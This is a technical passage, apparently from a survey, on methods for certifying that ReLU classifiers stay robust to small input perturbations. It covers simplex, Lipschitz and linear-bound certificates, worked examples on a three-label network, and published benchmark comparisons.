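The simplex certificate equals the true distance whenever the decision plane is nearer than every face. Suppose $d_i < P_{\min}$, and let $p$ be the point on the decision plane closest to $u$. Since $p$ is nearer to $u$ than any face, it lies inside the region, where the network and the affine map agree. The score at $p$ therefore equals the threshold, and a small step beyond $p$ in the same direction moves the score across it. The true distance $r_i^*$ is thus at most $d_i$. By the certificate, it is also at least $d_i$, so the two are equal.

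Label B is such a case. The closest point on its plane is $(1.9, 1.2)$, where $f_B = -1.9 + 2.4 - 0.5 = 0$. Because B's plane is also the nearest of the three, 0.224 is the exact distance for the whole label set.

If a face is nearer than a label's plane, the certified radius is the distance to that face, even if crossing it doesn't affect the label's score. Labels A and C both get a radius of 1.00 because hidden unit 2 switches off at $x_2 = 0$. C's score doesn't use unit 2, so leaving out that unit's face when certifying C would raise C's radius to 2.00. Every label whose plane lies beyond the nearest face gets the same radius, so a list of per-label certificates can hide large differences between labels.

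Large networks make this worse, because the certificate takes the minimum over all the hidden units. Suppose each unit's face independently had a 0.1% chance of lying within a given distance of the input. At least one face would lie that close for 0.2% of inputs with the two units of the example, 64% with 1,024 units, and 95% with 3,072. Real units aren't independent, but measurements by Croce and colleagues are consistent with this pattern. In ordinarily trained networks with a single layer of 1,024 hidden units, the decision plane was nearer than every face for only 0.02% of MNIST test images and 1.12% of images of German traffic signs. In their convolutional networks, the decision plane was not nearest for any image.

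### A second certificate, for two-layer networks

Singla and Feizi's decision boundary certificate avoids faces by considering the decision planes of all activation patterns at once. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

Let $u_0$ be the closest point at which label $i$ fails, and let $\varphi$ be its activation pattern. Then $u_0$ lies on the decision plane that belongs to $\varphi$, so its distance from $u$ is at least the distance from $u$ to that plane. Nobody knows $\varphi$ in advance, so the bound has to hold for all $2^N$ patterns of the $N$ hidden units. Two simplifications make this tractable. The gradient $W_i^{(2)}\mathrm{diag}(\varphi)W^{(1)}$ is never longer than $\|W_i^{(2)}\|_2\,\|W^{(1)}\|_2$, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Each entry of $\varphi$ may also take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1,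 which is a relaxation. This gives

$$\|u_0 - u\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\displaystyle\min_{\varphi \in [0,1]^N} \Big|\, b_i^{(2)} - t_i + \sum_n \varphi_n W_{in}^{(2)} z_n \Big|}{\|W_i^{(2)}\|_2\,\|W^{(1)}\|_2},$$

where $z_n$ is the value entering hidden unit $n$ at $u$.

The expression inside the absolute value is a relaxed version of the margin, and it is linear in $\varphi$. Its lowest value comes from switching on only the units with negative terms, and its highest from switching on only those with positive terms. If the lowest value is negative and the highest is positive, some choice of $\varphi$ makes the expression zero, and the certificate is zero. The certificate is nonzero only if the bias alone puts the score on the correct side of the threshold by more than the combined size of all the terms that move it the other way. This is hard to satisfy when 1,024 units contribute terms of both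 signs.

In the example, $z_1 = 2$, $z_2 = 4$ and $\|W^{(1)}\|_2 = 4$. The relaxed margins are as follows.

- For A, $2\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - 1$ ranges from −1 to 2, so the certificate is 0.
- For B, $-2\varphi_1 + 2\varphi_2 - 0.5$ ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, so the certificate is again 0.
- For C, $2\varphi_1 + 1$ ranges from 1 to 3. Its smallest size is 1, and the certificate is $1/(1 \times 4) = 0.25$.

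With more hidden layers, the states of units in different layers multiply each other, so the relaxed margin becomes a polynomial that is hard to minimise. Singla and Feizi therefore use the certificate only for two-layer networks.

### Dividing the margin by the layer norms

An older bound is simpler than either of these. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, and a weight matrix stretches distances by at most its norm. Multiplying the norms of all the layers therefore gives a Lipschitz constant $K_i$ for the score of label $i$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by at most $K_i\|\delta\|_2$. Label $i$ then keeps its status up to the radius

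$$\frac{|f_i(u) - t_i|}{K_i}, \qquad K_i = \|W_i^{(M)}\|_2 \prod_{k=1}^{M-1} \|W^{(k)}\|_2.$$

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states this radius for a classifier that answers one yes-or-no question, and a threshold readout is a row of such classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial centred on the corresponding result for a single winner, which divides the winner's lead by $\sqrt{2}$ times the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for two scores moving towards each other, so a threshold readout doesn't need it because each score is compared with a fixed threshold.

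In the example, the first layer has norm 4, and the second-layer rows for A, B and C have norms 1.031, 1.118 and 1. The radii are $2/4.123 = 0.485$ for A, $0.5/4.472 = 0.112$ for B and $3/4 = 0.75$ for C.

For a two-layer network, this bound is always at least as good as the decision boundary certificate, which takes more work to compute. The two have the same denominator. The certificate's numerator is a minimum over all patterns, including the pattern at $u$, where the relaxed margin equals the true one, so the minimum can't exceed the true margin. Singla and Feizi don't make this comparison.

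The simplex certificate and the norm product are harder to rank. The gradient at $u$ is never longer than $K_i$, so the distance to the decision plane is at least the norm-product radius. The norm product can therefore give the larger radius only when a nearby face limits the simplex certificate. Both are valid lower bounds, so a tester can compute both and keep the larger.

### The same function with different norms

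Two networks that compute the same function can have different norm products. For any positive $c$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$, so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves every score unchanged at every input but can change the norm product.

In the example, hidden unit 2 computes $\max(0, 4x_2)$ and has outgoing weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 0. Changing the unit to compute $\max(0, x_2)$, with outgoing weights of 1, 2 and 0, lowers the norm of the first layer from 4 to 1 and raises the three radii.

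| Certificate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 1.00 | 0.224 | 1.00 |
| Decision boundary | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Norm product | 0.485 | 0.112 | 0.75 |
| Norm product after rescaling | 1.41 | 0.224 | 3.00 |

For A and B, the rescaled norm product equals the true distance. Scaling in the other direction, to $\max(0, 40x_2)$, would shrink the three radii to 0.050, 0.012 and 0.075. The simplex certificate is the same in every version, because rescaling multiplies a unit's value and the length of its gradient by the same factor and does not change the affine map.

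Deep networks have a further problem that rescaling can't fully fix. A product of norms assumes that each layer stretches the change in its input as much as it can. But the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most, and inactive units remove part of the change. Ten layers with norms of 2 give a factor of 1,024, even if no real perturbation grows nearly that much. Brau and colleagues describe the resulting certificates as typically far too pessimistic for ordinarily trained networks.

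### The 2019 experiments

Singla and Feizi tested their certificates on small MNIST networks, all with a single predicted class. They compared the certificates with upper bounds on the true distance, given by the sizes of the perturbations that two attacks found. The attacks were iterative FGSM, which takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient, and DeepFool, which uses repeated linear approximations, as ML-DP does.

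The first network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units and decided whether a digit was above or below 5. The simplex certificate was significantly larger than the decision boundary certificate on every example, and both were smaller than the attacks' perturbations. The second network classified all ten digits with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. For some images, the simplex certificate was close to the DeepFool distance, so it was nearly tight. For others, the gap was wide, which could come from a loose certificate, a weak attack or both.

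They also compared running times, in seconds, with those of Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN-Ada, which bound the network's behaviour over a whole neighbourhood of the input.

| Network | Simplex | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | CROWN-Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0037 | 0.732 | 1.060 | 1.260 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0063 | 1.790 | 2.580 | 3.520 |
| CIFAR, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0387 | 12.70 | 20.90 | 20.70 |

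On the smallest network, the simplex certificate was about 200 times faster to compute than Fast-Lin and 340 times faster than CROWN-Ada. However, Singla and Feizi copied the times for the other two methods from other papers, so differences in hardware and code may account for part of the gap. They also never compared the sizes of the certificates, so we can't tell from the table whether the simplex certificate is far smaller than the others, which would make its speed of little use.

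Croce and colleagues had already compared the average certified $\ell_2$ radius from a single region with the average from a bound by Wong and Kolter, which relaxes each ReLU. On an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, the single-region average was 0.22 and the Wong and Kolter average was 0.69. On a similar network for clothing images they were 0.30 and 0.50, and on one for traffic signs both were 0.69. Croce and colleagues had trained all three networks to have large regions, which probably makes the single-region bound look better here than it would on other networks.

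### Training for larger regions

If nearby faces limit the certificate, one remedy is to train the network so that faces stay away from the data. Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss for each training input $x$:

$$\max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Here $d_B$ is the distance to the nearest face, $\bar d_D$ is the signed distance to the nearest decision plane (negative if the network misclassifies $x$), and $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are target distances. With a target of 0.5, a face at distance 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.6, and a face beyond 0.5 adds none. Penalising only the closest face would move one face per step, so in practice the regulariser averages over many, starting with the closest 10% of hidden units and narrowing to 2% during training.

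The table gives the share of test images for which the certificate is exact.

| Data and network | Exact, ordinary training | Exact, with penalty | Test error, ordinary | Test error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% | 1.59% | 1.51% |
| Clothing, one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% | 9.61% | 10.22% |
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% | 12.27% | 11.15% |
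| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.73% | 7.40% |

The effect varies widely. On traffic signs, a formula that had been exact for 1% of images became exact for almost all of them, with no loss of accuracy. On the convolutional network it was still exact for none, but larger regions helped other certificates there, because methods that relax ReLUs work best when few units can switch. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) had found the same side effect in several other kinds of robust training, which left a significant fraction of ReLUs provably unable to switch under the permitted perturbations. Larger perturbations increased the number that might switch.

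Both halves of the penalty matter. Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the half that pushes decision planes away. Wong and Kolter's bound then gave an average certified radius of 0.35 on MNIST, compared with 0.69 under the full penalty. For a ten-layer network on traffic signs, the radius was 0.12, compared with 0.64. Attacks did not clearly need to move inputs further for either version, so larger regions mainly made more of the existing robustness provable.

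The penalty can raise test error substantially on harder data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it raised test error from 23.3% to 40.9%, but it also lowered the proved upper bound on the error under $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.1 from 100%, which guarantees nothing, to 57.1%.

The exact cases also offer a rare chance to compare an attack's result with the true distance. Croce and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, then among the strongest, on a traffic-sign network, using images whose exact distance they knew. For 18.5% of the test set, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% larger than necessary, and in the worst case it was 235% larger. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while computing the bounds and exact distances took 1,701 seconds.

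For a threshold readout, the second part of the penalty would use the distance to the nearest label plane, with its sign taken from the true labels. Croce and colleagues trained only single-label classifiers, so they have no results on how well this works when an input must be far from all 80 label planes.

### Searching the neighbouring regions

A certificate that stops at a face can be extended into the region beyond it. Crossing a face normally switches exactly one ReLU, so the next region's affine map is easy to compute. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) uses this in an exact method called GeoCert. GeoCert keeps a list of all the faces and decision planes found so far, sorted by distance from the input, and repeatedly removes the nearest. If the nearest item is a face, GeoCert adds the faces and planes of the region behind it. If it is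 a decision plane, the search ends, and the distance to that plane is the true distance to failure. If the search is stopped early, the distance to the nearest item on the list is still a valid certified radius, since no failure can lie closer.

For label A in the example, the first item is the face $x_2 = 0$ at distance 1, where the simplex certificate stopped. Beyond this face, unit 2 is off and the score is $x_1 - 1$. The next item is A's decision plane at the point $(1, 0)$, so searching one more region raises the proved radius from 1.00 to the true 1.41. The regions are the same for every label, so one search can cover a whole label set.

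Jordan and colleagues also use Lipschitz constants to order the list. If the margin on a face is still large, any failure beyond it must be some distance further away, so the search can leave that face until later. This lets GeoCert start from Fast-Lip's bound and improve on it. Jordan and colleagues tested two networks that tell handwritten ones from sevens, averaging over 128 images. On the network with 70 hidden units, the exact $\ell_2$ distance was 1.555, which GeoCert found in 4.8 seconds. Fast-Lip took 0.01 seconds to prove a lower bound of 1.289. On the network with 40 units, the exact distance was 1.607 and GeoCert took 21.9 seconds. An existing exact solver was faster on both networks, taking 4.0 and 5.8 seconds respectively.

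The number of regions near an input can grow exponentially with the number of units. On a network with only 60 hidden units, neither exact method finished within five minutes per image. GeoCert still improved on Fast-Lip for all five images that Jordan and colleagues show, from 1.782 to 2.251 in one case but only from 1.319 to 1.356 in another.

GeoCert spends much of its time finding the true distance to each face, which requires solving an optimisation problem because a face is only a piece of a plane. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) instead measures the distance to the whole plane, using the same division as the simplex certificate. A graphics processor can do many of these divisions at once. The search visits every region that might lie within a chosen radius and certifies the input if it finds no decision plane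 within that radius.

If a decision plane lies within the radius, the method checks the closest point on it. If the prediction changes there, the method has found a counterexample. Otherwise it returns "unknown", because the plane may extend beyond the region in which it is valid. For example, label C's score in the starting region is $x_1 + 1$, which would reach zero at $x_1 = -1$, a distance of 3. For a radius of 4, the method checks the point $(-1, 1)$ and finds that C is still predicted there, because unit 1 switched off on the way. It therefore returns "unknown", even though C's score can never fall below 1.

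Fromherz and colleagues ran each method on 100 images with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 and a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table shows how many images each method certified and its median time.

| Network | Projection search | GeoCert | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 units | 87, 0.012 s | 82, 11 s | 58, 97 s |
| MNIST, 6 × 20 units | 79, 0.17 s | 49, 79 s | 0, over 120 s |
| MNIST, 9 × 20 units | 44, 7.4 s | 10, over 120 s | 0, over 120 s |
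| Clothing, 20 × 100 units, region-enlarging training | 86, 0.057 s | 42, over 120 s | 0, over 120 s |

The projection search returned "unknown" for at most seven images on any of these networks. The number of regions limits the search. It ran out of time on 37 images on the MNIST network with 180 units, but never on the clothing network, which has 2,000 units and was trained with Croce and colleagues' method. The data also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but region size evidently matters more than the number of units.

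A variant of the search returns a radius instead of a verdict, so it can be compared directly with Fast-Lin. On a clothing classifier with three layers of 1,000 units, the search proved an average radius of 0.083, and Fast-Lin proved 0.021. On another with four layers of 500 units, the averages were 0.124 for the search and 0.078 for Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin was faster on these large networks.

### Networks built for a known constant

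Researchers now design networks for which the norm-product bound is already tight, rather than tightening the bound for a given network. Brau and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product of these constants is then also at most 1, so the certificate for a label is the distance between its score and its threshold. One forward pass computes this distance for every label.

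Shrinking the weights easily gives a bound of 1, but it also shrinks the margins. An orthogonal weight matrix is a better choice because it preserves the length of every vector, so the affine layers don't loosen the product-of-norms bound. Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training is hard. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal, so in 2021 Singla and Feizi wrote each weight matrix in this form and extended the method to convolutions. Other methods use different formulas that also guarantee orthogonality. These methods add substantial computation, and most networks that use them have had no more than 32 million parameters.

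*LipNeXt* reaches one to two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues update the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric one, which a few terms of the exponential's series approximate accurately enough. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. They also replace ordinary convolutions with shifts of parts of the data, which mix neighbouring pixels. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the share of images both correctly classified and certified at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks, and larger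 models kept improving.

These certificates require building and training a new network, so they are no use for an existing ReLU classifier whose layer norms are large. The new networks often don't use ReLUs, because a ReLU maps −1 and −2 to the same output and so destroys some of the distance that the orthogonal matrices preserve. LipNeXt uses a variant of the absolute value instead. Attention layers, which most large models now use, have no simple Lipschitz bound. The published results are also for single-label image sets.

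Even when the constant is exactly 1, the certificate may not be exact. If the score changes more slowly than the bound allows on the way to the threshold, the true distance is larger than the margin. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which aim to close this gap by giving the score a gradient of length 1 everywhere near the boundary. Close to the boundary, the score then equals the distance to it, and the certificate equals the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

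## Bounding every label over the whole neighbourhood

A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs special training. For an existing ReLU classifier, a verifier can instead bound every label's score over all permitted perturbations. It picks a radius $\varepsilon$, computes a lower bound on the signed margin $m_i$ within that radius, and certifies label $i$ if the bound is positive. These bounds stay valid when ReLUs switch on or off, so they can extend past the nearest face, where the simplex certificate stops.

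### Intervals

The simplest method is interval propagation, which tracks a lower and an upper bound on every value the network computes. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the values entering its ReLUs have midpoints $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the interval $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. Repeating this up to the last layer takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

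In the three-label network, the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $(2, 1)$ fits inside a box in which each input varies by up to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ up to 1, this gives

$$a_1 \in [2-\varepsilon,\; 2+\varepsilon], \qquad a_2 \in [4-4\varepsilon,\; 4+4\varepsilon].$$

- A's lowest possible score is $(2-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon) - 1 = 2 - 2\varepsilon$, which is positive up to a radius of 1.00.
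- B's highest possible score is $(2+2\varepsilon) - (2-\varepsilon) - 0.5 = 3\varepsilon - 0.5$, which is negative up to a radius of 0.167.
- C's score is $a_1 + 1$. Since $a_1$ is never negative, the score is at least 1 at any radius, so C's certificate has no limit.

B's true distance is 0.224. The interval bound of 0.167 is lower because it combines the largest $a_2$ with the smallest $a_1$, which occur together only at the corner $(2-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)$ of the box. That corner is $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ away from the input, so it lies outside the ball. The bound equals B's exact radius in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where the permitted set is the box itself.

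Deeper networks add a second kind of error, which arises even when the permitted set is a box. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a small network whose inputs $p$ and $q$ lie between −1 and 1. Its first two hidden units are

$$y_1 = \max(0,\, p+q), \qquad y_2 = \max(0,\, p-q),$$

and a unit in the next layer receives $y_1 + y_2$. Intervals allow each unit to reach 2, so they allow a sum of 4. However, $y_1$ reaches 2 only at $q = 1$ and $y_2$ only at $q = -1$. The true maximum of the sum is 2. Later layers start from the inflated interval, so the error tends to grow with depth.

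### Two lines around each ReLU

Linear bounds reduce this error by keeping track of how each value depends on the input. A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, throughout the neighbourhood needs no approximation. Only an unstable neuron, with $l < 0 < u$, does. If its incoming value is $z$, its output lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

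The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin and is valid for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The main methods differ in how they choose this slope.

Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the hardness-of-approximation theorem, sets $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, making the two lines parallel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses $\alpha$ adaptively. It sets $\alpha$ to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, uses the same rule except when $u = |l|$.

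For a neuron with $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the upper line is $\tfrac34(z+1)$. Fast-Lin's lower line is $\tfrac34 z$, and the region between the two lines has an area of 3. CROWN's lower line is $z$, which reduces the area to 2. CROWN's region is never larger than Fast-Lin's, but a smaller area doesn't always give a better bound on a label.

### Substituting backwards to the margin

The verifier starts from the signed margin, which is an affine function of the last hidden layer:

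$$m_i = v \cdot a^{(M-1)} + c, \qquad v = s_i W_i^{(M)}, \qquad c = s_i\big(b_i^{(M)} - t_i\big).$$

It then works towards the input, one layer at a time:

1. Replace each unstable unit's output with its lower line if the unit's coefficient in $v$ is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Either choice can only lower the result.
2. Substitute $z = Wa + b$ from that layer and collect terms, which gives an affine function of the layer before.
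3. Repeat until only the input remains.

The result is a single affine function that lies below the margin throughout the neighbourhood:

$$m_i(\delta) \;\ge\; \lambda \cdot (x + \delta) + \kappa \;\ge\; \lambda \cdot x + \kappa - \varepsilon\,\|\lambda\|_*.$$

Here $\|\lambda\|_*$ is the Euclidean norm of $\lambda$ for an $\ell_2$ limit and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for an $\ell_\infty$ limit. An affine function has a closed-form minimum over a ball, so no optimisation software is needed.

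The lines in the first step depend on $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, so the verifier must compute these bounds first. It treats each hidden unit as an output and runs the same substitution, starting with the earliest layer. In the small network from Singh and colleagues, both first-layer units have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$. Their upper lines are $\tfrac12(p+q) + 1$ and $\tfrac12(p-q) + 1$. The $q$ terms cancel when these are added, leaving $p + 2$, so $y_1 + y_2$ is at most 3. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 4 because it bounds each unit separately.

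A ReLU satisfies two useful lower bounds, $0$ and $z$, and keeping both would be tighter. Singh and colleagues keep only one because the number of possible lower bounds would otherwise multiply with each substitution. A sum over 20 unstable units with positive coefficients would have $2^{20}$ of them, or about a million.

For a top-$k$ readout, the substitution should start from the score difference, not the two separate scores. Later in the example from Singh and colleagues, bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of −1 on their difference, while substituting backwards from the difference gives a lower bound of 1.

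### The three labels under linear bounds

Up to a radius of 1, neither hidden unit in the three-label network can switch, so the linear bounds are exact. B's score is at most $-0.5 + \sqrt5\,\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at B's true radius of 0.224.

For A, the lowest score is $2 - \sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. Beyond a radius of 1, unit 2 becomes unstable, with $l = 4 - 4\varepsilon$ and $u = 4 + 4\varepsilon$. Since $u$ is larger than $|l|$, CROWN uses a slope of 1, which makes the lower line $4x_2$. The unit computed the same function while it was on, so the formula for A doesn't change. It gives a radius of 1.414, which is again the true distance. The simplex certificate stopped at 1.00, where the unit switches.

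C depends only on unit 1, which becomes unstable beyond a radius of 2. CROWN again uses a slope of 1, so the bound is $f_C \ge x_1 + 1 \ge 3 - \varepsilon$, and the certified radius is 3. Interval bounds correctly gave no limit on the radius.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.00 | 0.167 | No limit |
| Fast-Lin | 1.410 | 0.224 | 3.24 |
| CROWN | 1.414 | 0.224 | 3.00 |
| Optimised slopes | 1.414 | 0.224 | No limit |
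| True distance | 1.414 | 0.224 | No limit |

*Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) describes linear bounds as typically tighter than intervals, which holds for A and B but not for C. The line $x_1$ is a valid lower bound on $\max(0, x_1)$, but it allows negative values that the unit cannot output. At a radius of 4, CROWN's bound on C's score is −1 and Fast-Lin's is −0.5, while the interval bound is 1. Fast-Lin's bound on C is tighter than CROWN's even though CROWN's region has the smaller area. A verifier can compute both the interval and the linear bound for each label and keep the tighter one.

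### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

Since every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, the verifier can search for the slopes that give the best bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes of all unstable neurons as variables and solve

$$\max_{\alpha \in [0,1]^n} \;\; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \;\; \lambda(\alpha) \cdot (x+\delta) + \kappa(\alpha).$$

The inner minimum has the closed form above. Gradient ascent can search for the outer maximum, using the same software and graphics processors that train networks. Stopping early is safe because the slopes at every step give a valid bound.

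For C at a radius of 4, the bound is $1 + \alpha(2 - 4) = 1 - 2\alpha$. Gradient steps reduce $\alpha$ to 0, which raises the bound to 1 and removes the limit on the radius. For A at a radius of 1.2, the bound is −0.2 if unit 2 has a slope of 0 and 0.303 if it has a slope of 1. The best slope is therefore 0 for C and 1 for A.

Slopes in early layers also affect the bounds $l$ and $u$ for later units. Xu and colleagues optimise these bounds together with the final bound, so the approximation of each ReLU can improve during optimisation.

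### Bounding all labels in one batch

To bound $L$ labels, the verifier stacks their $L$ coefficient vectors as the rows of a matrix and substitutes backwards for all of them at once, using one matrix multiplication per layer. This gives $L$ lower bounds, one for each signed margin.

Extra labels add little computation because they share the bounds on the hidden units. Zhang and colleagues put the total computation at $O(m^2n^3)$ for $m$ layers with $n$ units each, most of it for the hidden layers. For a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units and an input of about the same size, bounding the hidden units from both sides takes about 12,300 multiplications of a coefficient vector by a weight matrix. Bounding 80 label margins adds 320 multiplications, or 2.6%. Certifying that the top-3 set stays unchanged requires bounding 231 score differences, which adds 924, or 7.5%.

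Because $l$ and $u$ change with $\varepsilon$, a single division can't give the radius. Zhang and colleagues search for it by bisection, testing one radius after another. For the whole label set, ten tests narrow the range containing the radius to about a thousandth of its starting width. Finding a separate radius for every label takes more tests, since the labels fail at different radii.

Batching the labels saves less computation when the slopes are optimised, because the best slopes differ from label to label and the final substitution needs separate slopes for each row. If the verifier also tunes the hidden bounds for each label, it must recompute them up to 80 times. Running plain CROWN on all labels first, then optimising only for the labels it fails to verify, takes less computation.

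### Speed and tightness on real networks

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with Reluplex, the exact solver by Katz and colleagues, on networks small enough for both. The true distances were two to three times the certified radii, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, its radii were within 35% of those from linear programming, and usually within about 10%.

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin and with Fast-Lip, which bounds how fast the scores can change near the input. The table shows certified radii averaged over 100 images, each with one randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

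| Network and norm | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN | CROWN's gain over Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024, $\ell_2$ | 0.065 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024, $\ell_2$ | 0.004 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% |

On the CIFAR-10 network in the $\ell_2$ norm, CROWN took about 22 seconds per image and Fast-Lin took 13. These times are averages for one wrong class at a time. A whole-set radius is the minimum over all labels, so on the same network it would usually be smaller than the radius for a single wrong class.

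Related methods also handle larger networks. Singh, Gehr and colleagues report in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* that DeepZ, which like Fast-Lin uses two parallel lines, verified 97% of cases on a network with 88,500 hidden units. The $\ell_\infty$ limit was 0.1 and the average time was 133 seconds.

A program that implements a sound formula can still be unsound, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Singh and colleagues point out that the software for Reluplex and Fast-Lin ignores rounding errors, so it could in principle certify a false property. DeepPoly accounts for these errors. It can also certify robustness to image rotations, by dividing the range of angles into small intervals and bounding the network's outputs on each.

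### Tighter relaxations

A verifier can get tighter bounds by describing the possible ReLU outputs more precisely, but this takes more computation. In the small network, the true maximum of $y_1 + y_2$ is 2, so we can compare each upper bound with 2 to see how much each increase in precision helps.

| Relaxation | Upper bound on $y_1 + y_2$ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | About two forward passes for the whole network |
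| Two lines per neuron | 3 | One backward substitution per bound |
| Linear program with three lines per neuron | 3 | One linear program per bound |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41 | One optimisation over a matrix with a row for every unit |
| Joint constraints on both neurons | 2 | One convex hull per group, then a linear program |

The linear program keeps both lower lines for each unstable neuron:

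$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. A solver then finds the lowest margin possible under the constraints for all neurons together. An $\ell_2$ limit adds a quadratic constraint, but the problem stays convex.

The linear program's gain over linear bounds is smaller than it appears. For the same $l$ and $u$, linear bounds with the best slopes exactly match the linear program's bound, as Xu and colleagues explain. Optimising the slopes therefore solves the linear program approximately, without a general solver. In the small network the two bounds are equal because only the upper line limits the sum, and both methods use the same upper line.

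Semidefinite programming starts from an exact description of the ReLU. The output $a$ equals $\max(0, z)$ if and only if $a \ge 0$, $a \ge z$ and $a(a - z) = 0$. The last condition contains products of variables, which make the problem hard. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues, a condition that any matrix of actual products satisfies. This retains some information about how neurons vary together, and for the small network it gives a bound of $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. However, the matrix for a network with 10,000 units has about 100 million entries, and general solvers become impractical well before that size.

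### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had proposed many fast verifiers that relax each neuron separately, including Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. Another was Wong and Kolter's method, which solves the dual problem, an equivalent formulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that all of these verifiers fit one framework and cannot give tighter bounds than the linear program with triangles. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

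They then measured how much methods could still improve before reaching the barrier. Their method LP-ALL solves a linear program for each of the two bounds on every hidden neuron, then another for each score difference. This gives the best result any method in the framework can reach. LP-ALL takes too much computation for regular use. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes.

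One set of experiments bounded the robust error, which is the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies under some perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ limit. PGD, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, gives a lower bound. Certificates give an upper bound, because every uncertified image counts as a possible error. The exact solver had an hour per image, and its result is a range if it did not finish on every image. The results below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

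| Training | Limit | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | LP-ALL (upper bound) | Wong and Kolter (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

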